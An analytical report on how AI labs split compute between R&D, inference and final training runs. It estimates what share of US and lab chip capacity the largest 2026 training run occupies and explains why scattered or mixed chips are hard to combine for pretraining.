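Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 ahead of a planned stock market listing, is the best evidence on how a leading lab now spends its compute budget. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. On that estimate, inference cost less than $3.0 billion. If the rest was R&D, then R&D's share was above two thirds, compared with about 60% in 2025.

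Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold between those two half-years, so one would have expected inference to take a larger share of its compute. The likely explanation is that each dollar of inference compute now brings in much more revenue, at least $5.50 compared with about $1.70 in 2025. Some of this large, rapid increase could come from accounting differences between the leaked projections and the filing. But the filing is much better evidence than the projections, and it suggests that Anthropic puts most of its compute into R&D even while its sales are growing extremely fast.

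In the third quarter, spending became a less reliable guide to the number of chips. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the amended filing of November 2 that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, including $5.0 billion for compute under short-term commitments. Anthropic describes this compute as significantly more expensive than compute under multi-year contracts. If the short-term compute cost twice as much, the same chips would have cost about $7.5 billion at long-term prices, much closer to the roughly $6 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent in the second quarter.

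The price difference can also distort the split. If Anthropic rented the expensive chips mainly to keep up with customer demand, inference's share of spending is higher than its share of the chips. If Anthropic rented them mainly for research, it is lower.

OpenAI's 2026 budget is larger still, at about $50 billion, but that total isn't broken down. If it were split evenly, as in 2025, $25 billion would go to R&D, five times as much as in 2024. Anthropic's figures suggest that the R&D share could be higher, but OpenAI has far more users, around a billion, which favors a larger share for inference. R&D spending of $20 to $30 billion seems a reasonable guess.

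Anthropic's compute spending is catching up with OpenAI's. It has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, when it was $433 million, while OpenAI's has grown threefold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Short-term contracts inflate the most recent part of Anthropic's growth.

### How much of R&D goes to final training runs

Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for about $480 million, or 9.6%, of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. It listed the models released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release, then estimated what each final run would have cost at cloud prices.

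Most of that was for one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch had better evidence on the cluster than on the number of FLOP, so it multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the rental price. It used ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle values are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12:

63,000 × 122 × 24 × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. If the three uncertainties are independent, the 90% interval for the product is about $170 million to $900 million. GPT-4.5 alone could therefore have taken 3% to 18% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. The often-quoted 10% is a central estimate, uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction. The share would have been much lower in a year without a run like GPT-4.5.

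*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeats the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai. Both labs publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate the FLOP used to train each one. Denain and Wu converted FLOP into dollars by dividing by the speed a chip achieves in practice and multiplying by its rental price. They assumed the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, with a rated speed of about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A pretraining run of 10^24 FLOP at 25% of that speed would take 1.1 million chip-hours and cost about $2.2 million at $2 an hour.

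By this method, final runs took 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The estimates assume that chips reach 15 to 35% of their rated speed in pretraining and cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. These two ranges alone produce 90% intervals of roughly 6% to 25% for Z.ai and 11% to 45% for MiniMax. The intervals overlap each other and the one for OpenAI, so the differences between the three labs may be noise.

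Denain and Wu also consider another explanation. A lab at the frontier has to try many ideas to find the few that work at scale. A lab that is behind can skip some of those experiments by learning from publications and rumors, or by training on a leading model's outputs, so final runs should take a larger share of its budget. MiniMax fits this explanation, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's even though it was also behind.

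MiniMax's share may be higher simply because it also makes video models. One of them, Hailuo 02, cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, compared with the company's R&D compute budget of about $141 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This estimate is slightly too low because the calculation removes the video models' final training runs but not the research behind them.

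The total compute budgets used to calculate these shares may also be too low. Z.ai's budget covers what it paid outside companies for compute but not the hardware it owns, so the true share is probably below 12.3%. For MiniMax, Denain and Wu use $141 million for the four quarters up to September 2025, but Epoch AI elsewhere attributes $142 million to the last three of those quarters. If the three-quarter figure is right, the full year's spending was higher and the share of final runs was lower than 22.6%.

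All these shares are of spending. Final runs would make up a larger share of FLOP, because engineers keep chips busier during a final run than during experiments, which involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Spending is the more useful measure for a construction freeze because it includes chips that researchers have reserved but left idle, which a final run could take over.

Based on OpenAI's 2024 figures, its R&D compute was about ten times the compute used for final training runs that year. Adding the inference chips would have raised the ratio to 14. A single run had less room to grow, because it used a larger share of compute while it was running than over the full year. GPT-4.5 ran for about a third of a year. If OpenAI's spending had been even over the year, the run would have used about 24% of R&D compute while it lasted. It could then have been roughly four times as large with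 all of the R&D compute, and nearly six times as large with the inference chips as well. In 2024, OpenAI could therefore have moved much more compute to a final run from experiments and unreleased models than from serving customers. By 2025, R&D and inference used about equal amounts of compute, so taking chips from customers would have added much more than in 2024.

### Inference inside research

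Dividing compute into R&D and inference shows what the compute is for but not what the chips are doing, because much of R&D now consists of running models. The main example is reinforcement learning, where a model generates attempts at tasks, which is almost the same work for a chip as answering a customer's question.

Generating tokens uses less of a chip's rated speed than pretraining does, because the chip spends more time waiting for data from memory. Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning runs at 5 to 20% of rated speed in their main text, but 1 to 10% in their appendix. A stage of training that runs at 10% of rated speed needs two and a half times as many chip-hours per FLOP as one that runs at 25%. As labs do more reinforcement learning, a final run's FLOP count becomes a worse guide to how many chips it occupied.

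The overlap also makes many statements about "inference's share of AI compute" hard to interpret. For example, a lab might spend half its compute on R&D and half on serving users, and use 40% of its R&D compute to generate attempts, write synthetic training data and run agents for its staff. Its inference share would be 50% if counted by purpose and 70% if counted by what the chips do. Forecasts of a single industry-wide percentage mean little unless the forecaster specifies which method they used and whether they included advertising systems and other uses outside the labs.

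Staff use of agents makes the categories even harder to separate, and it has grown rapidly. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing and testing a program. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, valued at the prices outside customers pay. OpenAI's agents together worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organization, up from less than one before June.

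The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart of this spending, in which the median was near zero in February, about $150 in June, not much higher in July, and about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that researchers got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that spending by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month. OpenAI's follow-up report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), put the median at $2,400 a day at list prices, four times the August figure.

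As a rough estimate, this usage might take 2.5% of OpenAI's compute budget, if that budget is $50 billion. The median understates the total because some researchers use far more than others. In August, the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. If usage followed a log-normal distribution, which is common for such lopsided data, the average was about $3,800 a day. If usage was just as uneven when the median reached $2,400, the average would have been about $15,000, though this is an extrapolation, not a figure OpenAI reported. At that rate, a research staff of 1,000, a round number used for illustration, would use $3.8 billion a year at list prices over 250 working days. The compute itself costs less than the list price. If it costs a third as much, the bill is about $1.3 billion.

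Agents for staff are probably still a small part of the total, but if they keep doubling every month, they will reach 80% of the same budget in five months. OpenAI would have to slow the growth well before then or take chips from something else. This complicates a lab's decision about what to give up for a larger training run, because the inference its researchers depend on is growing faster than any other use for which there are figures.

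A safety incident at OpenAI in August 2026 gives some idea of how readily compute moves within R&D. On August 7, the company restricted research on its Astra models to more secure environments because of early evidence that the models might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease. These percentages imply that Astra-class reinforcement learning had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the workloads OpenAI analyzed, and that total use in those workloads fell by only 2 or 3%.

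Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, so chips that one project gave up went quickly to the next. A lab therefore seems able to reassign chips within days, at least for this type of work. But a final training run that took over R&D compute would displace experiments that researchers wanted to do.

### Should training and inference cost about the same?

Before most of these figures were available, Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argued that labs should use similar amounts of compute for training and inference. The argument started from the coincidence that training one model took nearly as much compute as generating a year of OpenAI's output. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models at the time trained on around 10 trillion tokens, and each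 token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference, so training a model was equivalent to generating about 30 trillion tokens.

The proposed explanation is that a lab can trade training compute against inference compute and get the same quality of answers. It can train a smaller model for longer, which takes more compute in training but less for each answer. Or it can use less compute for training and more per answer, for example by having the model reason at length or produce many answers and pick the best. As a rule of thumb, ten times more training compute allows ten times less inference compute for the same results.

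By the rule of thumb, a lab needs the least total compute for a given quality of service when it splits that compute evenly between training and inference. A lab that uses 1 unit on training and 100 on inference could serve its users equally well with 10 units on each, which would cut its total from 101 to 20. A lab that uses 100 on training and 1 on inference could save just as much by moving to the same split.

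A 1% increase in training compute might not save exactly 1% of inference compute. Suppose it saves *r*%. If a lab uses *T* for training and *I* for inference, a 1% increase in training adds 0.01*T* and saves 0.01*rI*. The lab should train more if the saving is larger than the addition, and less if it is smaller. Total compute is lowest when the two are equal, so *T*/*I* = *r*. With *r* = 2, for example, a lab with 300 units should use 200 for training and 100 for inference.

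The split is therefore not very sensitive to the exchange rate. Training would have to save inference at a rate above ten to one, or below one to ten, for one of them to use more than ten times as much compute as the other. The methods that Epoch AI reviewed have rates well within that range. Training smaller models on more data can cut inference about fivefold in exchange for about 16 times as much training, which implies that training should take 37% of the total. Generating many answers, where a program can check them with little compute, can replace a thousandfold increase in training with a millionfold increase in inference, which implies that training should take 67%.

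OpenAI's even split in 2025 probably matches the argument mostly by coincidence, because the argument concerns the compute used in a model's final training run. Most R&D compute goes to experiments, and a lab can't predictably make answers cheaper by running more of them. If all R&D is counted anyway, the American labs fit reasonably well, with R&D between one and three times inference. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its R&D cost 20 times as much as its inference.

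Comparing inference with final training runs is a closer test of the argument, and the match is surprisingly good. OpenAI's inference in 2024 cost about four times as much as its final runs. At MiniMax, inference cost about 1.6 times as much at an annual rate, and at Z.ai about two thirds as much. In all three cases the two costs are within a factor of ten of each other, as predicted, though the periods don't line up exactly and the estimates for final runs are rough.

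But labs mostly serve a model after the year they train it, and usage is growing fast. OpenAI spent about $0.5 billion on its final training runs in 2024 and about $8 billion on inference in 2025, or 16 times as much, which is outside the predicted range. Some of that inference came from models OpenAI trained after those runs, so the right ratio is lower, but it could still be close to ten. The theory gets the order of magnitude about right but is too imprecise to predict how OpenAI will use its $50 billion.

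Labs have good reasons to depart from it. Epoch AI notes that labs can't foresee demand for their models, that compute bought later is cheaper, and that memory speed may limit inference more than training. Labs could also run out of known ways to save inference compute by training more. If a lab has already made its models as small as it can without losing quality, more training won't save any more inference compute, and inference can keep growing without a matching rise in training.

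The theory is more useful for estimating what a lab would lose by departing from its preferred split during a freeze. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute, split evenly between training and inference, with a one-to-one exchange rate between the two. Quality then depends on training multiplied by inference, which is 50 × 50 = 2,500. If the lab moves half of its inference chips to training, the product falls to 75 × 25 = 1,875. A lab with 87 units, split evenly, would do about as well, so the move lowers quality as much as losing 13% of all its compute. Moving 80% of the inference chips gives 90 × 10 = 900, which is as bad as losing 40% of all its compute.

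On these assumptions, a moderate shift of compute from inference to training leaves users only a little worse off, because the larger model makes up for most of the lost inference. But the lab has to take the chips from its users when the training run starts, months before the new model is ready.

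## What share of US capacity does the largest training run take?

The largest training run of 2026 probably occupies about 2% of the AI chips running in the United States while it is under way. Over a full year, it uses about 0.5% of the country's chip-hours. The lab that trains the model commits something like 10 to 30% of all its chips to the run.

### The calculation

To find how many chips a run needs, divide its total FLOP by the FLOP that one chip performs over the whole run:

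chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (rated FLOP per second per chip × utilization × seconds)

Utilization is the fraction of its rated speed that a chip reaches in practice. Take a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP that lasts three months, or 7.9 million seconds, at 40% utilization:

1.3 × 10^27 ÷ (2 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7.9 × 10^6) ≈ 206,000 H100e

If the chips are H100s, they draw about 300 megawatts of IT power.

Nobody has disclosed a run of exactly this size, but it fits what OpenAI has said about GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released on September 3, 2026. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said at a briefing that the company pretrained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate data center in Texas, according to 第一财经's *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026). The chips were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell model, according to Revell's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*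 (2026). Each is worth about 2.5 H100e, so 100,000 make 250,000 H100e. Three months at 40% utilization would give 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. OpenAI did not give the length of the run or the utilization, so the total could easily be 50% lower or higher.

The United States had 9 to 12 million H100e running at the end of 2025, so a run on 206,000 H100e uses 1.7 to 2.3% of that capacity at its peak. The run lasts a quarter of a year, so it would use about 0.5% of a year's chip-hours if capacity stayed constant. But capacity did not stay constant in 2026. If it rose from 10 to 27 million H100e over the year, it averaged about 17 million, and the run used 0.3% of the year's chip-hours.

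### The same run as a share of one lab

No lab has 10 million H100e. The table compares the run's 206,000 H100e with median estimates of what each of the five leading labs had at the end of 2025. The last column gives the headroom if the lab used all its chips for the run.

| Lab | Fleet (millions of H100e) | Peak share of the lab's fleet | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 12% | 8 |
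| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 13% | 8 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 17% | 6 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 21% | 5 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 33% | 3 |

A calculation based on power gives similar results. A run that draws 300 megawatts takes 15 to 30% of the power of a lab with 1 to 2 gigawatts. But the share depends on which chips the run uses. OpenAI could get 206,000 H100e from about 82,000 GB200s, which would draw 170 megawatts, or 9% of the 1.9 gigawatts it had.

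The largest training run may take 0.5% of American compute and 20% of its lab's compute, depending on which share is measured. The annual share measures how much of the country's computing goes into the model, so it is the right figure for comparing the run's total cost or electricity use with that of everything else the chips do. It is a poor guide to how much larger the run could be, which depends on the peak share. The national peak share gives a physical upper limit. At 2%, a run could be 50 times as large if it took over every accelerator in the country, including those that rank advertisements and those that belong to the lab's competitors. Based on the run's peak share of the lab's own fleet, the lab could make it 3 to 8 times as large without anyone else's chips.

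OpenAI's spending in 2024 is consistent with the lab-level figures. A run that takes 12 to 33% of a lab's chips for three months uses 3 to 8% of the lab's chip-hours for the year. OpenAI put about 7% of its compute spending into final training runs that year, mostly for GPT-4.5.

GPT-4.5's peak share also fits, though less precisely. Epoch AI thinks the run, on about 63,000 H100s, probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. OpenAI's fleet grew from roughly 100,000 to 390,000 H100e during 2024, so it had perhaps 220,000 in July, of which GPT-4.5 took 28%. The spending figures for 2024 imply a lower share, about 17%. The two estimates differ either because OpenAI had more chips than the power-based estimate suggests, or because it paid more than the assumed $2.12 an hour for many of them.

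A lab would be reluctant to go much above these shares. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025. Josh You said that tying up around half of them for three months "would be pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI also needed them to serve users and run experiments, and did not expect a new pretraining run of that size until 2027. OpenAI probably reached that size a year earlier with Astra, and could do so more comfortably because its fleet had grown so much. Astra's 250,000 H100e were 14% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 and perhaps 7% of its fleet in mid-2026.

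### Changing the assumptions

The next table varies one assumption at a time and uses a US stock of 10 million H100e.

| Case | H100e needed | Peak share of US capacity | Annual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% utilization, three months, 8-bit | 206,000 | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| 20% utilization | 411,000 | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| 60% utilization | 137,000 | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 16-bit numbers | 411,000 | 4.1% | 1.0% |
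| Nine months | 69,000 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Five such runs at once | 1,030,000 | 10% | 2.6% |

The range for utilization comes from past training runs described in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The number format matters because an H100 does about half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers as on 8-bit ones. Combining the pessimistic cases for utilization and number format could count the same loss of speed twice, since the two partly overlap. A chip that reaches 50% of its 16-bit speed does as much work as one that reaches 25% of its 8-bit speed, and outsiders often cannot tell which a lab achieved.

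A lab that trains a model over three times as long needs a third of the chips, which lowers the run's peak share of capacity but not its annual share. Epoch AI estimates that training times for the largest language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense.

A lab fixes much of its hardware and methods when it starts a run, and both keep improving. Epoch's central estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware performance per dollar 1.35-fold, so waiting a year makes a given budget about 4.05 times as effective. If a lab must finish by a fixed date and trains for *L* years, the run's effective compute (compute adjusted for algorithmic progress) is proportional to *L* × 4.05^(−*L*). A longer run has more time to compute, but it starts earlier with worse hardware and algorithms. The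 product is largest when *L* = 1/ln(4.05), or 0.71 years (8.6 months). Uncertainty in the two rates gives a range of 6 to 14 months.

The share depends most on the number of labs. If all five labs in the earlier table did a run of this size at the same time, they would need about a tenth of US capacity. Five is also a reasonable multiplier for the annual share. Epoch projected that all notable AI models in a year would together use about five times the training compute of the largest one, because there are a few models near the frontier and many small ones.

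Epoch projected that all this training would use an average of 1 gigawatt over 2026, which is more than the table implies. Five 300-megawatt runs of three months each would average 375 megawatts over the year. Epoch's figure is probably higher partly because it assumed the largest run would keep growing at its historical rate, which would make it bigger than 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP by 2026. But even 1 gigawatt would be only about a tenth of US capacity at the start of the year, and a smaller share by the end.

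### What labs have disclosed about real runs

Labs used to publish enough about their models for outsiders to calculate the training compute, but there is much less evidence about the largest recent models.

| Model | What is known | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days | Leak |
| GPT-4.5 | 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days | Inference, partly from satellite images |
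| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Inference from vague company statements |
| GPT-5 | Less compute than GPT-4.5 | Inference |
| GPT-6 Astra | More than 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs | Disclosure of the chips, but not of the FLOP |
| Claude Mythos, Claude Fable, Gemini 4 | No comparable public figures | None |

The largest training run with a published estimate from Epoch AI is that of Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in 2025. Epoch estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million, based on what was known about Grok 4's predecessor, Grok 3, and the company's statements about how much it had scaled up.

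The estimates of FLOP and chip-hours imply that each chip averaged 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP per second. That is 28% of an H100's peak 8-bit speed, which is unremarkable, or 57% of its peak 16-bit speed, which would be unusually high. So either xAI did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, or one of the two estimates is somewhat off.

The 246 million hours equal 28,000 H100s running for a year. US capacity averaged roughly 6 million H100e in 2025, so Grok 4's annual share was about 0.5%, the same as that of the hypothetical run on 206,000 chips. Its peak share depends on how many chips xAI used at once. If xAI used all 200,000 of the older chips in Colossus 1, the run would have taken 51 days and occupied 3 to 4% of US capacity in the middle of 2025. With half as many chips, it would have taken twice as long and had half the peak share.

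OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, though it had previously used about 100 times more with each whole-numbered version of GPT. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to extra compute becoming more useful after pretraining than during it. Until about September 2024, labs typically used 100 times more compute on pretraining than on later stages such as reinforcement learning. Then researchers found ways to train models to reason at length, and a small amount of extra compute in the later stages began to improve models a lot.

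In Epoch's illustrative example, a lab could use the new methods to cut pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million and get the same performance, with later training still at $2 million. The tenfold reduction is a rough estimate and varies between benchmarks.

Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have given OpenAI the benefit of both, but OpenAI lacked the time, according to Epoch. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive on a big model, and good practice tasks, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. A smaller model was also cheaper to serve, though Epoch isn't sure how much this mattered.

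The explanation is plausible and fits the growth of OpenAI's R&D spending in the same period. Counting experiments, OpenAI used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller. The size of a lab's largest run is therefore an unreliable measure of how much compute the lab puts into research. That size also depends on what the lab thinks is the best use of its chips at the time, and a lab may choose a smaller run when it has the compute for a larger one, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

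Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5, and it very probably did. Astra's cluster had about four times as much capacity as the central estimate for GPT-4.5's cluster, so the run would have used less compute only if it had been much shorter or less efficient.

Estimates of the size of Anthropic's and Google's latest runs are mostly guesswork. Informal guesses for Claude Mythos are around 10^27 FLOP, but they start from the size of Anthropic's fleet and assume what fraction of it went into the run, so using them to estimate that fraction would be circular. Amazon's Project Rainier campus, with its 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025, could do about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months at 40% utilization. Anthropic could have exceeded that only with a longer run, better utilization or chips from other sites. No single known campus sets a similar limit for Gemini 4, since Google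 spreads its TPUs over many data centers.

### Adding reinforcement learning

The calculation so far treats a training run as all pretraining. This made little difference when training after pretraining took only 1% as much compute. But according to one estimate that Epoch cites, by 2025 labs could scale up reinforcement learning tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning would go from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, after which it could grow only as fast as the total compute budget.

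Reinforcement learning also takes more chip-hours per FLOP than pretraining. If chips run at 10% of their rated speed during reinforcement learning, which is within the range Denain and Wu assume, and at 40% during pretraining, each FLOP of reinforcement learning takes four times as many chip-hours. Reinforcement learning with a quarter of pretraining's FLOP would then double the chip-hours of the whole run and raise its annual share from 0.5% to 1%. If reinforcement learning used as many FLOP as pretraining, the annual share would be 2.6%.

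The peak share doesn't have to change, because reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and can use the same chips. But in the second case, reinforcement learning would occupy those 206,000 H100e for a whole year. A lab that wanted to finish sooner would use more chips, and the peak would then come during reinforcement learning.

Some evidence suggests this happened at OpenAI in 2026. When the company restricted work on its Astra models in August, the changes it reported implied that reinforcement learning on these models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the workloads it analyzed. OpenAI probably had 3.5 to 4 million H100e by then. If half of them were for R&D and the analyzed workloads covered all of R&D, reinforcement learning on Astra had been using 450,000 to 500,000 H100e, which is about twice the size of the cluster OpenAI described for Astra's pretraining and 2 to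 3% of US capacity at the time.

Both assumptions could be wrong, and the workloads probably included experiments and several models, not just one final run. The estimate still suggests that counting only the pretraining cluster may understate how many chips a new model uses. A reasonable guess is that the largest run of 2026, including reinforcement learning, takes 1.5 to 4% of US capacity at its peak and 0.5 to 2% over the year.

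### Growth so far

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. That is a total increase of roughly 10,000-fold. The growth came from more chips, faster chips and longer training runs. Longer runs account for about 1.4-fold growth a year, which leaves about 3.6-fold a year from growth in the computing power used at one time.

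The world's stock of AI chips grew about threefold in 2025, so on these trends the largest run's peak share should rise by about a fifth each year. Recent evidence suggests it has fallen instead. GPT-4.5's 63,000 H100s were probably about 3% of US capacity in mid-2024, if the US stock was growing at the same rate as world sales. Astra's 250,000 H100e were about 2% in early 2026.

Astra also looks small compared with the trend in total FLOP. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, fivefold annual growth would give about 3.3 × 10^27 by September 2026, twice the central estimate for Astra. Even at 60% utilization, three months on 250,000 H100e would reach only 2.4 × 10^27. Some of the gap could be reinforcement learning, which the estimate for Astra leaves out, and another lab may have done a larger, undisclosed run. But the largest runs have probably grown more slowly than fivefold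 a year recently, while the stock of chips kept growing quickly. The labs have therefore built up some room for larger runs.

### The calculation for late 2026

OpenAI may soon use some of that room. When Huang congratulated OpenAI on Astra, he said another 400,000 GPUs would come online next. 박 (2026) points out in *젠슨 황 "GPU 40만개 추가 가동"…AI 인프라 더 커진다* that Huang did not say when, or whether they were for training. If they are the same kind of chip as the first 100,000, all 500,000 will draw a little over 1 gigawatt of IT power. So 1 gigawatt is a sensible guess for the power used by the largest run behind a 2027 model, though OpenAI could well use many of the chips for other things.

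A gigawatt of these chips provides about 1.2 million H100e. Three months at 40% utilization would give:

1.2 × 10^6 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7.9 × 10^6 ≈ 7.6 × 10^27 FLOP

This is almost five times the central estimate for Astra, so a run of this size in 2027 would put growth back on its historical trend.

The United States will probably have 20 to 35 million H100e running at the end of 2026. The largest training run would use 3.4 to 6% of that capacity at its peak, and around 1% over a year if capacity stopped growing. If five labs did runs of this size at the same time, they would need 6 million H100e, or 17 to 30% of national capacity. That is unlikely, because SpaceXAI and Meta Superintelligence Labs may not have enough chips to spare for such a run.

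The largest run's share of a single lab's fleet would probably grow by a smaller factor than its share of the national stock. Forecasters cited by Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, and a 1-gigawatt run would take 17 to 20% of a fleet that size. If these forecasts include chips that cloud companies use to serve the labs' models, each lab may control only 3 to 4 gigawatts, and the run would take 25 to 33%. Headroom in the national stock falls from about 50 in the first calculation to about 20 in the second, mainly because the run grows sixfold while the stock less than triples. Within their own fleets, OpenAI had headroom of 8 and Anthropic 6 in the first calculation, and each would have between 3 and 6 in the second.

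## Which chips could technically join a frontier training run?

A million chips scattered over fifty data centers can't pretrain one model as efficiently as a million chips on one campus, because pretraining normally requires all the chips to exchange results every few seconds. It is therefore wrong to count every H100e as equally useful for pretraining, as a headroom figure does. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across data centers, since chips can generate practice attempts almost independently of each other.

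### A training step

Pretraining consists of hundreds of thousands of nearly identical steps. The cluster holds many copies of the model, each on its own group of chips. In every step, each group processes a different part of the next batch of text, predicts the tokens, and calculates how to adjust each parameter to improve the predictions. The groups then average these adjustments, called gradients, over the network. Each group applies the same average to its copy, which keeps the copies identical.

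Every group must wait for the slowest one to deliver its gradients before starting the next step. If one group takes 12 seconds to do work that the others finish in 10, the whole run takes 20% longer.

Exchanging gradients also takes a lot of bandwidth. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters trains on 80 trillion tokens in 100 days. With 100 million tokens per step, the run has 800,000 steps of 10.8 seconds each. At 2 bytes per parameter, one set of gradients is 2 terabytes. Two data centers that share the run would each have to send the other that much in every step:

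2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10.8 seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10^12 bits per second

Each exchange would take 53 minutes over an internet connection of 5 gigabits per second (Gbps). A modern pair of optical fibers carries tens of terabits per second, so the exchange is feasible between sites that have their own fibers. Leading models probably have several times more parameters in total, because they use only some of them for each token, so they would need correspondingly faster links.

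Distance matters less than bandwidth for this exchange. A signal crosses 2,000 kilometers of fiber in about 10 milliseconds, which is negligible in a 10-second step. But the chips within a group often split each layer of the model between them and must exchange results several times per layer. With 100 layers and four exchanges per layer, a 10-millisecond delay per exchange adds 4 seconds to every pass through the model, and a step may need many passes. The chips that share a layer therefore have to be close together, while whole copies of the model can be far apart.

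### Memory, chip generations and software

A group of chips also needs enough memory. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter: the parameter, a more precise copy of it, its gradient, and two running averages that help set the size of its next adjustment. A model with a trillion parameters would need 16 terabytes, which would fill 200 H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

Serving the same model takes 1 terabyte of memory in an 8-bit format, plus some for users' conversations. Two servers with eight H100s each can hold that. An inference site may therefore consist of many small groups of chips that can each run the model but can't train it, and the network between the groups may be too slow to combine them for training. Newer hardware makes this less of a problem, because the 72 chips in one Nvidia GB300 rack have about 20 terabytes of memory in total.

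Adding older chips can slow a run down. If a lab added 100,000 A100s to 100,000 B200s and gave every chip the same amount of work, the B200s would sit idle until the A100s finished, and the combined cluster would deliver only about 67,000 H100e, less than a third of what the B200s deliver alone. Dividing the work in proportion to speed avoids this, but the A100s then add only about 15% to the B200s' output. In a run that uses 8-bit floating-point numbers, they add about 7%, because A100s don't support that format and have to use slower 16-bit arithmetic.

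Chips from different designers also need different software. Nvidia's chips use its CUDA platform, while TPUs and Trainium chips have their own compilers and libraries. Engineers have to rewrite and tune the most demanding parts of a training program for each. The chips also round numbers slightly differently, which makes errors in a mixed run harder to trace.

*The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) describes software and a large developer community as Nvidia's traditional advantage, although OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Oracle have all become TPU customers. Google's new software for running PyTorch, the most popular AI framework, on TPUs was still in private beta in September, according to SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026).

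Anthropic has the most varied fleet of the leading labs. It has committed to more than a million TPUs, about 400,000 bought and 600,000 rented, and SemiAnalysis reports that it uses them mainly for training. According to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, it also runs Claude on over a million Trainium chips. But using three kinds of chips for separate jobs is much easier than combining them in one, and no lab has publicly described a frontier pretraining run that did so. Counting its whole fleet, Anthropic had a headroom of about six at the end of 2025. If roughly half of that fleet was Trainium, a run on a single kind of chip could have grown only about threefold.

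### Hardware failures

The more chips a run uses, the more often one of them fails. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 150,000 has a failure every three and a half minutes, and a cluster of 1.2 million has one every 26 seconds.

Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues at Google DeepMind simulated clusters with this failure rate in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). They measured goodput, the share of the cluster's time that goes into useful training steps. A standard run, which stops for every failure, had a goodput of 72% with 150,000 chips and 27% with 1.2 million. "Elastic" training, which drops the affected chips and continues with the rest, raised goodput to 88% and 58%.

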